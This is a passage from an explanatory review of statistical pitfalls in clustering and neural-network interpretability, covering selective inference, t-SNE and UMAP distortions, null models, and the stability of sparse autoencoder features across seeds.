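Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and split them at their mean, which is roughly what k-means does if we ask for two groups. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, so they differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. Within each half, the standard deviation is only about 0.6, because we have cut off the other side of the curve. The standard t-test divides the difference by its expected random error:

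t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

If we had split the numbers by tossing coins, t would have fallen between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, and a value of 13 would be extremely unlikely. A researcher who forgot where the groups came from would conclude that there are two populations, although there is only one. More data makes the error worse. With 10,000 draws, the difference is still about 1.6, but t rises to about 130.

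The test is calculated correctly, but it assumes that we fixed the groups without looking at the values, and we used the values to make the groups. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) describes this mistake as common in biology, where researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. The paper demonstrates it with 600 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell with no known subgroups in this dataset. Hierarchical clustering divided the cells into groups of 64, 428 and 108, and a standard test gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for each pair of groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups had the same mean.

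Gao and colleagues show that holding out data doesn't fix the problem either, if we cluster one half of the sample, assign the points in the other half to those clusters, and test only the second half. In the bell curve example, clustering the first sample gives a cut-off near zero. When we assign 100 new draws to the two clusters, those above the cut-off go into one and those below it go into the other. The new groups again differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and t is again about 13. The draws are new, but we have still used their values to decide which group they belong to. Holding out data would help only if we assigned the points using something independent of the values we then test.

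### A test that allows for the clustering

Gao and colleagues keep all the data and change what they compare it with. They start from the probability

P(‖X̄₁ − X̄₂‖ ≥ ‖x̄₁ − x̄₂‖ | the algorithm returns clusters 1 and 2)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the centres of the two clusters in the observed data, and X̄₁ and X̄₂ are the centres of the same two sets of points in imaginary data where their true means are equal. The condition after the bar limits the calculation to datasets that would have produced these same two clusters, and the probability is how often their centres would lie at least this far apart. Cutting a bell curve in half always leaves a wide gap between the two centres, so under this condition such a gap is not unusual.

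This probability depends on unknown quantities, so Gao and colleagues also hold fixed everything about the data except the distance between the two centres. We can picture sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and rerunning the algorithm at each distance to see whether it returns the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres were 4 units apart and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value then compares 4 only with distances of at least 2.8. For several common types of hierarchical clustering, they can calculate exactly which distances leave the clusters unchanged, without rerunning the algorithm.

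On the 600 T cells, the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, so there was no longer evidence of subgroups. On a sample of 200 cells from each of three different types, the clusters matched the types almost exactly and the corrected p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷, so the method still detected real groups.

The corrected test can also miss real groups. Gao and colleagues clustered 107 female penguins by bill and flipper length and tested six pairs of clusters. For the one pair from a single species, the standard test gave p = 0.004 and the corrected test gave 0.59, a clear improvement. But three of the five pairs from different species had corrected p-values above 0.05, including one of 0.71. The corrected test has little power when the observed distance between clusters is only just large enough for the algorithm to return them. A large corrected p-value is therefore weak evidence that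 two groups are the same.

The method also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of known width. Researchers have to estimate that width in practice, and Gao and colleagues show that overestimating it is safe with large samples. Statisticians are still working on this problem, as the title of *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) indicates.

Even with better estimates, the test would only check whether two means differ, and means can differ without any gap between the groups. Suppose cells vary smoothly from immature to mature, and we cut this gradient in the middle. The cells on one side are more mature on average, so a correct test should find a difference given enough data, but it would be a mistake to conclude that there are two types of cell.

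### Pictures made with t-SNE and UMAP

Many researchers look for clusters by eye in a two-dimensional plot, which they trust more than a p-value. A study might measure thousands of genes in each cell, so that each cell is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Researchers usually flatten such data with t-SNE or UMAP, which they also use to plot the activations and responses of language models.

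t-SNE and UMAP both find each point's nearest neighbours in the original space and try to keep them close together in the plot. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) compares the process to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP uses stronger attraction than t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter. The same data can therefore look more or less clustered depending on which method we use.

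Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that these pictures are so distorted that biologists shouldn't explore data with them. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening and found that, on average, fewer than 14 were the same. They also ranked the distances between cell types, and the correlations between the original rankings and those in the picture were 0.4 or less. Some of this distortion is unavoidable. They cite a theoretical result that it would take at least 1,842 dimensions to guarantee that the distances among 10,000 cells are preserved to within 20%.

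To show how little the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots mean, Chari and Pachter wrote a program that arranges cells in the outline of an elephant. By their measures of the distances between cell types and the spread within them, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as the t-SNE and UMAP plots.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected to the measures. They pointed out that nobody designed t-SNE or UMAP to preserve distances, and that biologists mostly want to know which cells belong together. They therefore checked how often a cell's neighbours in the picture were of the same type as the cell itself. This was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 62% for the elephant and for a simple linear projection. Fewer than 40% of a cell's original ten nearest neighbours remained in any of the pictures, but the replacements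 were usually cells of the same type. The type labels came from earlier clustering, which could have biased the comparison, so they repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

Lause and colleagues have the better case in the dispute over the elephant, since a picture can lose distances and still keep cell types together. But they tested whether known groups stay separate in the picture, while a researcher looking for unknown groups has to decide whether the islands in a picture are real. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that we can't always infer the strength of the original clustering from a t-SNE picture, and gives an example with two distinct islands although all the points were almost equally far apart in the original data. It also proves that t-SNE can't show an extreme outlier, whatever the data. So t-SNE will usually show strong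 clusters if the data contains them, but seeing clusters in the picture is much weaker evidence that the data contains any.

Continuous data can break up in the same way. Chari and Pachter ran UMAP on a standard test shape, a flat sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. The sheet could split into separate pieces, depending on how many neighbours they told the program to consider. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) explains that such breaks occur because these methods don't apply a continuous map to the data, so points that start close together can end up far apart.

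UMAP makes random choices as it runs, so its pictures can differ even when the settings are identical. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) gives an example of two UMAP pictures made with the same settings, only one of which placed points from one class in the middle of another.

Agreement between a picture and a clustering can also mislead. Chari and Pachter note that common software packages for cell data build one graph of nearest neighbours and use it both to cluster the cells and to draw the picture. If the graph is wrong, the clusters and the islands in the picture will probably both be wrong.

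The pictures are still useful for checking data quality and suggesting ideas. For example, a batch of faulty measurements may form its own island, or two supposed cell types may overlap completely. Lause and colleagues recommend the pictures for this work, provided researchers then confirm what they find in the original high-dimensional data. They agree with Chari and Pachter that nobody should base further calculations on the two-dimensional positions. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between islands even when their method doesn't preserve them.

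### Summarising a continuum

Clustering can still be useful when there are no natural groups. People's heights vary continuously, but it still makes sense for a clothing company to make a few sizes. Hennig calls this constructive clustering, and we can judge it by how much information the groups keep.

If we split the bell curve in half and replace every number with the average of its half, the two averages account for about 64% of the variance. The best three groups account for about 81%, and the best four for about 88%. Each extra group adds less than the one before, and no number of groups stands out. If the data came from two well-separated populations, two groups would account for nearly all the variance and a third would add very little. We can still divide the bell curve into three groups for convenience, as long as we don't claim to have discovered them in the data.

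Modules in a network can serve the same purpose. Guimerà and colleagues give the example of Europe's roads, which link each town mainly to others nearby. Like the ring, this network has high modularity simply because it is spread out in space. Its modules still correspond roughly to countries, which differ in language and customs. A traveller could therefore learn a lot from the modules, even though the roads alone give little reason to draw a border in one place rather than a few towns further on.

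Treating the edge of a group as a real boundary can mislead us. About a fifth of the numbers drawn from a bell curve lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean. If we split the curve at the mean, many numbers just above the split are closer to those just below it than to the average of their own group. The two-group summary is least accurate for these numbers, so any conclusion that depends on which side they fall should be based on the original values.

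## What must a grouping beat to count as learned structure?

Clustering returns groups for almost any input, so we can judge a grouping in a trained network only by comparison. A researcher who says that training produced a module has to rule out other explanations, such as chance, the network's design or patterns already in the input. A null model is a version of the system in which we know one of these explanations to be true. If the same analysis finds equally good modules in the null model, the original finding is no evidence against that explanation.

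### The dead salmon

A well-known brain-imaging analysis found structure where there couldn't be any. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 small volumes, called voxels. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the signal differed significantly in 16 voxels, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

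We would expect about eight of 8,064 voxels to pass that threshold by chance. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to clump, which makes them look more convincing than scattered ones. Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests in two ways, by limiting the family-wise error rate (the chance of getting any false positives) and by limiting the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the reported results). No voxels remained after either correction, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

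Every major software package for brain imaging already included such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the full paper that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, but only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference session did. According to the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the salmon study changed how researchers think about the problem.

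### Eight null models

The salmon result shows that a pattern can appear by chance, but chance is only one of the rival explanations for a pattern in a neural network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can easily build null models of networks, and recommends several of the null models below.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
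|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled features: shuffle each measurement separately among the items | Each measurement's set of values | Relations between measurements | The measurements vary together |
| Permuted labels: hand out the labels at random | The activations and the number of items with each label | The link between labels and activations | The groups match the labels better than chance |
| Degree-preserving rewiring: swap the ends of randomly chosen edges | The number of edges at each node | Which nodes are linked | The pattern of links matters, beyond how many each node has |
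| Shuffled weights: rearrange the trained weights within each layer | The architecture and the exact weight values | The arrangement of the weights | The structure depends on how training arranged the weights |
| Random initialisation: use fresh starting weights | The architecture | Everything the network learned | Training produced the structure |
| Reinitialised blocks: use fresh weights in some layers only | What the other layers learned | What those layers learned | Those layers contribute to the structure |
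| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between activation vectors | The role of each individual unit | Individual units have a special meaning |
| Partly trained checkpoint: use a copy saved during training | What the network learned early | What it learned later | Later training added the structure |

Some null models are much easier to beat than others. Tall people tend to be heavier, for example, so a table of real heights and weights has more structure than a copy with the heights shuffled among people, even though people don't fall into separate groups by size. Beating shuffled features therefore shows only that the measurements are related. To show that there are clusters, we need to beat a null that keeps the relations but has no clusters, such as a single bell-shaped cloud of points with the same correlations.

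A null can also be impossible to beat because it leaves the claimed structure intact. If we cluster activation vectors by distance, every rotated copy gives the same clusters and the same score, because rotation doesn't change distances. Rotation is a useful null when someone claims that a particular unit detects dates. After a rotation, each unit's activation is a mixture of the old ones, so if the claim is right, the original unit should detect dates better than the mixtures do.

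Training changes the sizes of a network's weights as well as their arrangement, so shuffled weights and random initialisation are different baselines. If a trained network beats fresh starting weights but not its own shuffled weights, which keep the trained sizes, the sizes alone may explain its advantage over the fresh weights.

### How to run the test

We first choose a statistic, a single number that should be high if the claim is true, such as a network's best modularity score. We choose it in advance, because if we tried ten statistics and reported the most impressive one, luck would often be enough to make it stand out. We then make B null copies of the system and run the whole analysis on each. This includes any choice that depended on the data. If we tried every number of clusters from two to ten on the real network and kept the best, each null copy gets the same nine tries. Finally,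 we calculate

p = (1 + number of nulls at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

If none of the 199 null networks is as extreme as the real one, p = 1/200 = 0.005. If three are, p = 4/200 = 0.02. We add 1 to the numerator and denominator because we count the real network as one of the draws. If the rival explanation is right, the real network is no different from the other 199 and has a 1 in 200 chance of scoring highest. The test is valid for any number of null networks, but with B null networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 when B = 20.

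A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect, so we also need to report how far the real score is above the average null score. Researchers often divide this gap by the standard deviation of the null scores, but the result can mislead when the null scores are nearly identical, because even a tiny gap is then many standard deviations wide.

If we test 100 modules separately at a threshold of 0.05, we should expect about five false positives when none of the modules is real. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold of 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 nulls, which takes a lot of compute if each null involves a large model. We can use fewer nulls if we record only the highest module score from each null copy and compare each of the 100 modules with these maxima. The resulting p-values already account for all 100 tests, and 199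 nulls are enough to reach a p-value of 0.005.

### What random networks pass on

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the salmon study on a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. At every layer, they measured how strongly the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p < 0.05. The paper calls this the easy case because correcting for multiple tests removes the result.

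The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. It predicted sentiment better than chance, and the number of tests they ran wouldn't fully explain this. Even a random network responds to the word "awful" in a fairly consistent way, so the averaged vector probably contains some information about which words were in the sentence. A probe can learn which parts of that information go with bad reviews.

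In a larger test, the researchers compared trained BERT with 100 random copies on 1,000 sentences. Every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer did significantly better than the random copies, though the later layers came closer. When the probe had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies.

A third test used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, though the researchers described the trained layers' improvement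 over the random ones as slight.

In their study of SAEs on random transformers, Heap and colleagues used three kinds of random copy: the model before training, a copy with new weights drawn to match the average and spread of the trained ones, and a copy with weights drawn the same way except for the embeddings, which were kept from the trained model. On several standard measures of SAE quality, the copies with matched weights resembled the trained models more closely than the untrained models did. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. If so, comparing a trained model only with its untrained version can make an effect of weight size look like an effect of learned content.

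Their idea that random weights preserve the sparse structure of language starts from a simple calculation. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, so an SAE may still find it. Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on artificial data and on word vectors. The outputs were often easier to describe with a few active features than the inputs. Random layers may therefore strengthen sparse structure as well as preserve it, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect dominates in transformers.

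The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. The signal from its brain held no information about the photographs, so the active voxels were noise. A random network's activations do hold information about its input, and a probe trained on them can work on new sentences. A high score on a random network need not be a false positive unless a researcher takes it as evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that a layer may hold information about parts of speech even if it fails to beat the random copies, and that the quantity of interest is how much the trained model adds.

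How hard a random network is to beat probably depends on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many concepts correspond to rare words, so the text is already sparse in a meaningful way. A knight fork is a useful concept in chess, but no single symbol marks it and it needn't be rare.

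Heap and colleagues tested one family of models on one text dataset and mostly used one language model to write and score the descriptions. They explicitly don't claim that SAEs capture only what they also find in random transformers.

### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. This tests the rival explanation that any large dictionary of features would do well, whether or not its features match anything the model uses. Their main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model.

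In one baseline, the researchers fixed the decoder, the part of an SAE that holds the features' directions, at random values and trained the rest. In another they fixed the weights of the encoder, which computes how active each feature is. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). These are the results for one type of SAE, averaged over three runs:

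| SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The concepts in the third column include sentiment and profession, and random guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing the features can, for example, make the model output that Paris is in Japan without also changing its output about which language Parisians speak. In a single run of automatic labelling, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

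Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but their headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure. The frozen decoder comes closest at predicting concepts but does badly at editing. The soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE but is worse at predicting concepts. In 30 comparisons across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30, on predicting concepts in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three runs per SAE, the tests could easily have missed some real differences.

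The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its features must stay close to their random starting points, but they can still move a long way towards a given concept's direction, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that they have almost no chance of matching it closely. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a feature that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a perpendicular direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So the soft-frozen SAE can learn a good deal about the model, and its high scores don't show that random features are enough. Raising the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows about 0.31 in a perpendicular direction, lowered the editing score only slightly, to 0.68.

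The fully frozen decoder is better evidence against the concept-prediction measure. Its directions didn't change during training, yet it scored within 0.03 of the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the measure uses the best one. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and they didn't test related methods such as transcoders.

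### One set of findings under stricter nulls

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much a study's conclusions can depend on its null models. Kendiukhov used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, two transformers trained on gene activity in single cells. Most concerned the vectors these transformers use to represent genes. About 40 of the 141 gave results in the expected direction, roughly 27 of these beat the first null model he used for them, and fewer than 15 passed his strictest audit.

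One hypothesis was that the gene vectors form loops, as they might if the models had learned cycles in which genes regulate one another. In scGPT, the loops were stronger than in data with shuffled features in 11 of 12 layers for lung cells and in all 12 for immune cells. But when Kendiukhov rewired the graph of nearest neighbours and kept each gene's number of neighbours, none of 24 tests was significant. He concludes that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours. But rewiring scrambles the neighbours, so the result suggests instead that a graph with random neighbours can have loops just as strong. For the comparison with shuffled features, Kendiukhov used 20 shuffles per test and reports a p-value of 0.006 for one layer. Counting 20 shuffles can't give a value below 1/21, so the reported value must depend on some further assumption.

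Another hypothesis was that the models place genes close together if one regulates the other. Kendiukhov measured how well different distances separate such pairs from unrelated pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A distance based on random walks between neighbouring genes improved on straight-line distance by 0.017, and the gain was significant in all three tissue datasets. He then permuted the labels only among gene pairs with similar coexpression, which is how closely two genes' activity rises and falls together. Against this null, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the datasets. Much of the original gain probably came from the models placing coexpressed genes together.

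Larger effects were no more likely to beat the null models than small ones. One measure improved the separation of gene pairs by 0.112, among the largest gains in the study, but beat its null models in only one of six combinations of tissue and data split. Kendiukhov's most robust finding came from a measure based on communities of neighbouring genes and whether regulators switch their targets on or off. This measure improved the separation by 0.094 and beat the null models in every combination tested. When he added more biological annotations, the gain rose to 0.134, but the null models accounted for so much of it that no combination passed.

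In the final audit, a signal had to exceed the 95th percentile of every type of null. Three of nine combinations passed, and only immune tissue passed on average. Kendiukhov suggests that gene regulation in immune cells may actually be more modular, or that the databases he checked against may cover it better. His counts also call for some caution. The AI system proposed new hypotheses after seeing earlier results and built on the successful ones, so the hypotheses that passed are partly variations on the same few findings.

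Whether a stricter null is fairer depends on the claim being tested. A gene that regulates another changes its activity, so coexpression is partly a result of regulation. By matching pairs on coexpression, Kendiukhov removed some of the evidence that a model could have used to learn about regulation. The matched null is appropriate for testing whether a model has learned more about regulation than coexpression reveals. Permuting the labels is enough to test the weaker claim that its gene vectors carry any information about regulation.

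## Does the grouping return when the analysis is repeated?

A grouping can beat every null model and still depend on arbitrary details of the analysis, such as which texts the researcher sampled or which random numbers the algorithm started from. We can test how much these details matter by repeating the analysis, but what we can conclude from getting the same grouping again depends on what we changed between runs.

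| What changes | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New data from the same source | The grouping isn't a quirk of one sample | The method may impose the same grouping on any sample |
| New clustering seed, with the same data and settings | The algorithm reaches the same answer from different random starts | Almost everything about the system |
| Different algorithm or setting | The grouping doesn't depend on one method's assumptions | The methods may share a bias |
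| Retrained network, with the same design but new starting weights | This kind of training tends to produce the grouping | Whether the network uses it |
| Different model | The grouping comes from something the models have in common | Whether that is the task, the design or the training text |

Changing the clustering seed takes little compute, but getting the same groups again is weak evidence that they are real, because an algorithm that makes no random choices returns the same groups every time on any data. Retraining the network is much more informative, but a group that fails to return may still have been real in the original network, since two networks can learn to do the same task in different ways.

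Results can also be stable under one kind of repetition and unstable under another. *PhysSAE* (2026) trains three SAEs from different seeds on each of several networks that solve physical equations. Features matched across these SAEs have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of causal localisation is stable across networks trained from different seeds.

### Measuring agreement between two groupings

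Group names are arbitrary, so group A in one run may be group B in another. The Rand index avoids this problem by comparing pairs of items. It is the share of pairs that are either in the same group in both groupings or in different groups in both.

Suppose one run splits eight items into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, and another splits them into {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8}. There are 28 pairs. Six are together in both runs and ten are apart in both, so the Rand index is 16/28, or 0.57. This sounds like moderate agreement, but two random groupings would also agree about many pairs. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement we expect by chance:

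ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs together in both runs. If a and b are the numbers of pairs together in each run and N is the total number of pairs, then E = ab/N is the value of S we expect from random groupings with the same group sizes, and M = (a + b)/2. Here a and b are both 12, so E = 144/28 ≈ 5.14, M = 12 and

ARI = (6 − 5.14) / (12 − 5.14) = 0.125

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The second run differs from the first only in that it swaps one item from each group. Of the 35 ways to split eight items into two groups of four, 17 match the first run at least as well as the second run does, so this much agreement is hardly evidence that the grouping returns. With two groups of 50 items and the same swap, the ARI would be about 0.92.

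### SAEs trained from different seeds

SAE features don't divide tokens into separate groups, because several features are active on each token. Researchers therefore compare two SAEs by matching their features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The study uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. It counts a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

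Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. In SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features tracked real patterns in the text. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. Its similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was just 0.10. Someone who trained only the other SAE might never have learned that such a feature existed.

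Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

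The 75% and 42% figures don't necessarily conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller SAEs, and compared only decoder directions. Overlap tends to fall as SAEs grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), SAEs trained from two seeds shared 91.8% of features at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Size may not explain the whole drop, because the largest SAEs also had twice as many features active at once, and Paulo and Belrose found that this lowers overlap.

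The Pythia-160M and GPT-2 experiments trained every SAE on the data in the same order, so they measured only the effect of the starting weights. The starting weights also affect how features seem to influence each other. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features on each token, and used graphs to predict how changing one feature affects features in the next layer. A graph transferred from one seed to another lost much of its content when each SAE kept only its own selected features. The lost content was on features that scored slightly too low to be selected.

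Unstable features seem to matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the SAE's reconstruction, then removed four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less. The automatic descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often than those of stable features (38.9% against 11.3%).

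Some types of SAE are more stable than others. In ordinary ReLU SAEs, which penalise activity instead of fixing the number of active features, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable. But these SAEs explained about 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main type in the study. So a researcher who chose an SAE for stability alone could end up with a worse account of the activations.

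Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable share fell sharply. Repeating the analysis therefore revealed a difference that automatic labelling can miss.

### Are SAE features canonical units?

If SAEs found the network's true parts, we would expect those parts to be what Leask and colleagues call canonical, meaning unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The seed experiments count against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties with eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

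To test completeness, the researchers looked for features in larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that smaller ones lacked. The 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest features in the 768-feature SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice as much as the larger SAE's.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described 49,152 features as combinations of 2,304 simpler ones, about four for each. Given descriptions of the simpler features, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time (guessing would give 20%). Many features have recognisable parts, but the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Leask and colleagues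 studied only two language models, and say they don't know whether canonical units exist.

### When several explanations fit equally well

If the disagreements came only from small samples, more data would solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. With only 5 million activations, one type of SAE reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference, but just 2.2% of its features met the strict test for matching the reference's features. With 50 million, 28.9% did. The paper's proof that the features converge assumes, among other things, that the best solution is unique apart from the order of its features.

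When that assumption fails, the features are non-identifiable, meaning several answers fit equally well even with unlimited data. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate this with artificial activations built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can learn the plane and still choose different directions within it on each run.

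They think something similar happens in GPT-2, because the unstable features of different SAEs occupy much the same region of activation space. But by their measure, that region effectively spans about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable features. Agreement on such a large region is much less informative than agreement on a plane would be. The unstable share leveled off at about 8% after training on 10 billion tokens, so more training alone seems unlikely to remove it.

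Non-identifiability also affects explanations of how a network computes its answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either holds. These are different algorithms with the same outputs, so looking inside the network ought to tell us which one it uses.

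The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to examine every circuit, or sub-network connecting inputs to outputs. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

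They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They required changes inside the network to have the same effect as the corresponding changes in the algorithm. Even with this stricter test, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The count of 45,543 exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in a different set of units counts as a separate explanation. But the problem got worse as the networks grew. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two units in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network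 that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Whether language models have the same problem is unknown, because nobody can list all their circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of this ambiguity. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and it helps to restrict what counts as an explanation, for example by requiring simplicity. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Choosing the simplest would hide the others, so researchers need more targeted interventions.

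### Why stability can mislead

Repeating an analysis may not reveal this ambiguity. A search that always starts with the lowest-numbered units and stops at the first perfect circuit will return the same one of the 85 every time.

A biased method can also find the same artefact in fresh data, as k-means does when it cuts a single bell curve in half. If we run k-means on two separate samples of 10,000 numbers from that curve, the two cuts typically group fewer than 1% of the numbers differently, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is about 0.97. Larger samples make this false split more stable.

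Repeated analyses sometimes agree because they share a choice that nobody thought to vary. Balagansky and colleagues successfully matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss real structure because its groups change between runs. Suppose points lie evenly around a circle, as hues do on a colour wheel, and we ask for two clusters. Every cut through the centre is equally good, so each run may return a different one. If two cuts are at right angles, the ARI is about zero, even though the circle is real and both runs are consistent with it.

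These mistakes matter because researchers often use stability to choose the number of clusters, as von Luxburg (2010) reviews in *Clustering stability*. Mourer (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, points out that stability can't detect when the number is too small. For example, if four tight clumps form two pairs that are far apart, asking for two clusters gives the same two pairs every time. Mourer therefore requires that the clusters be stable and that none of them can be stably divided further, which would rule out the two pairs.

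The stability score can be unsuitable for the clustering method. To compute one common score, the analyst clusters each half of the data separately, then assigns points in one half to the nearest cluster centre from the other. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (2020) warns that this is inappropriate for methods that can form long, straggling clusters, whose members may be far from their own centre.

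### What to report instead of one partition

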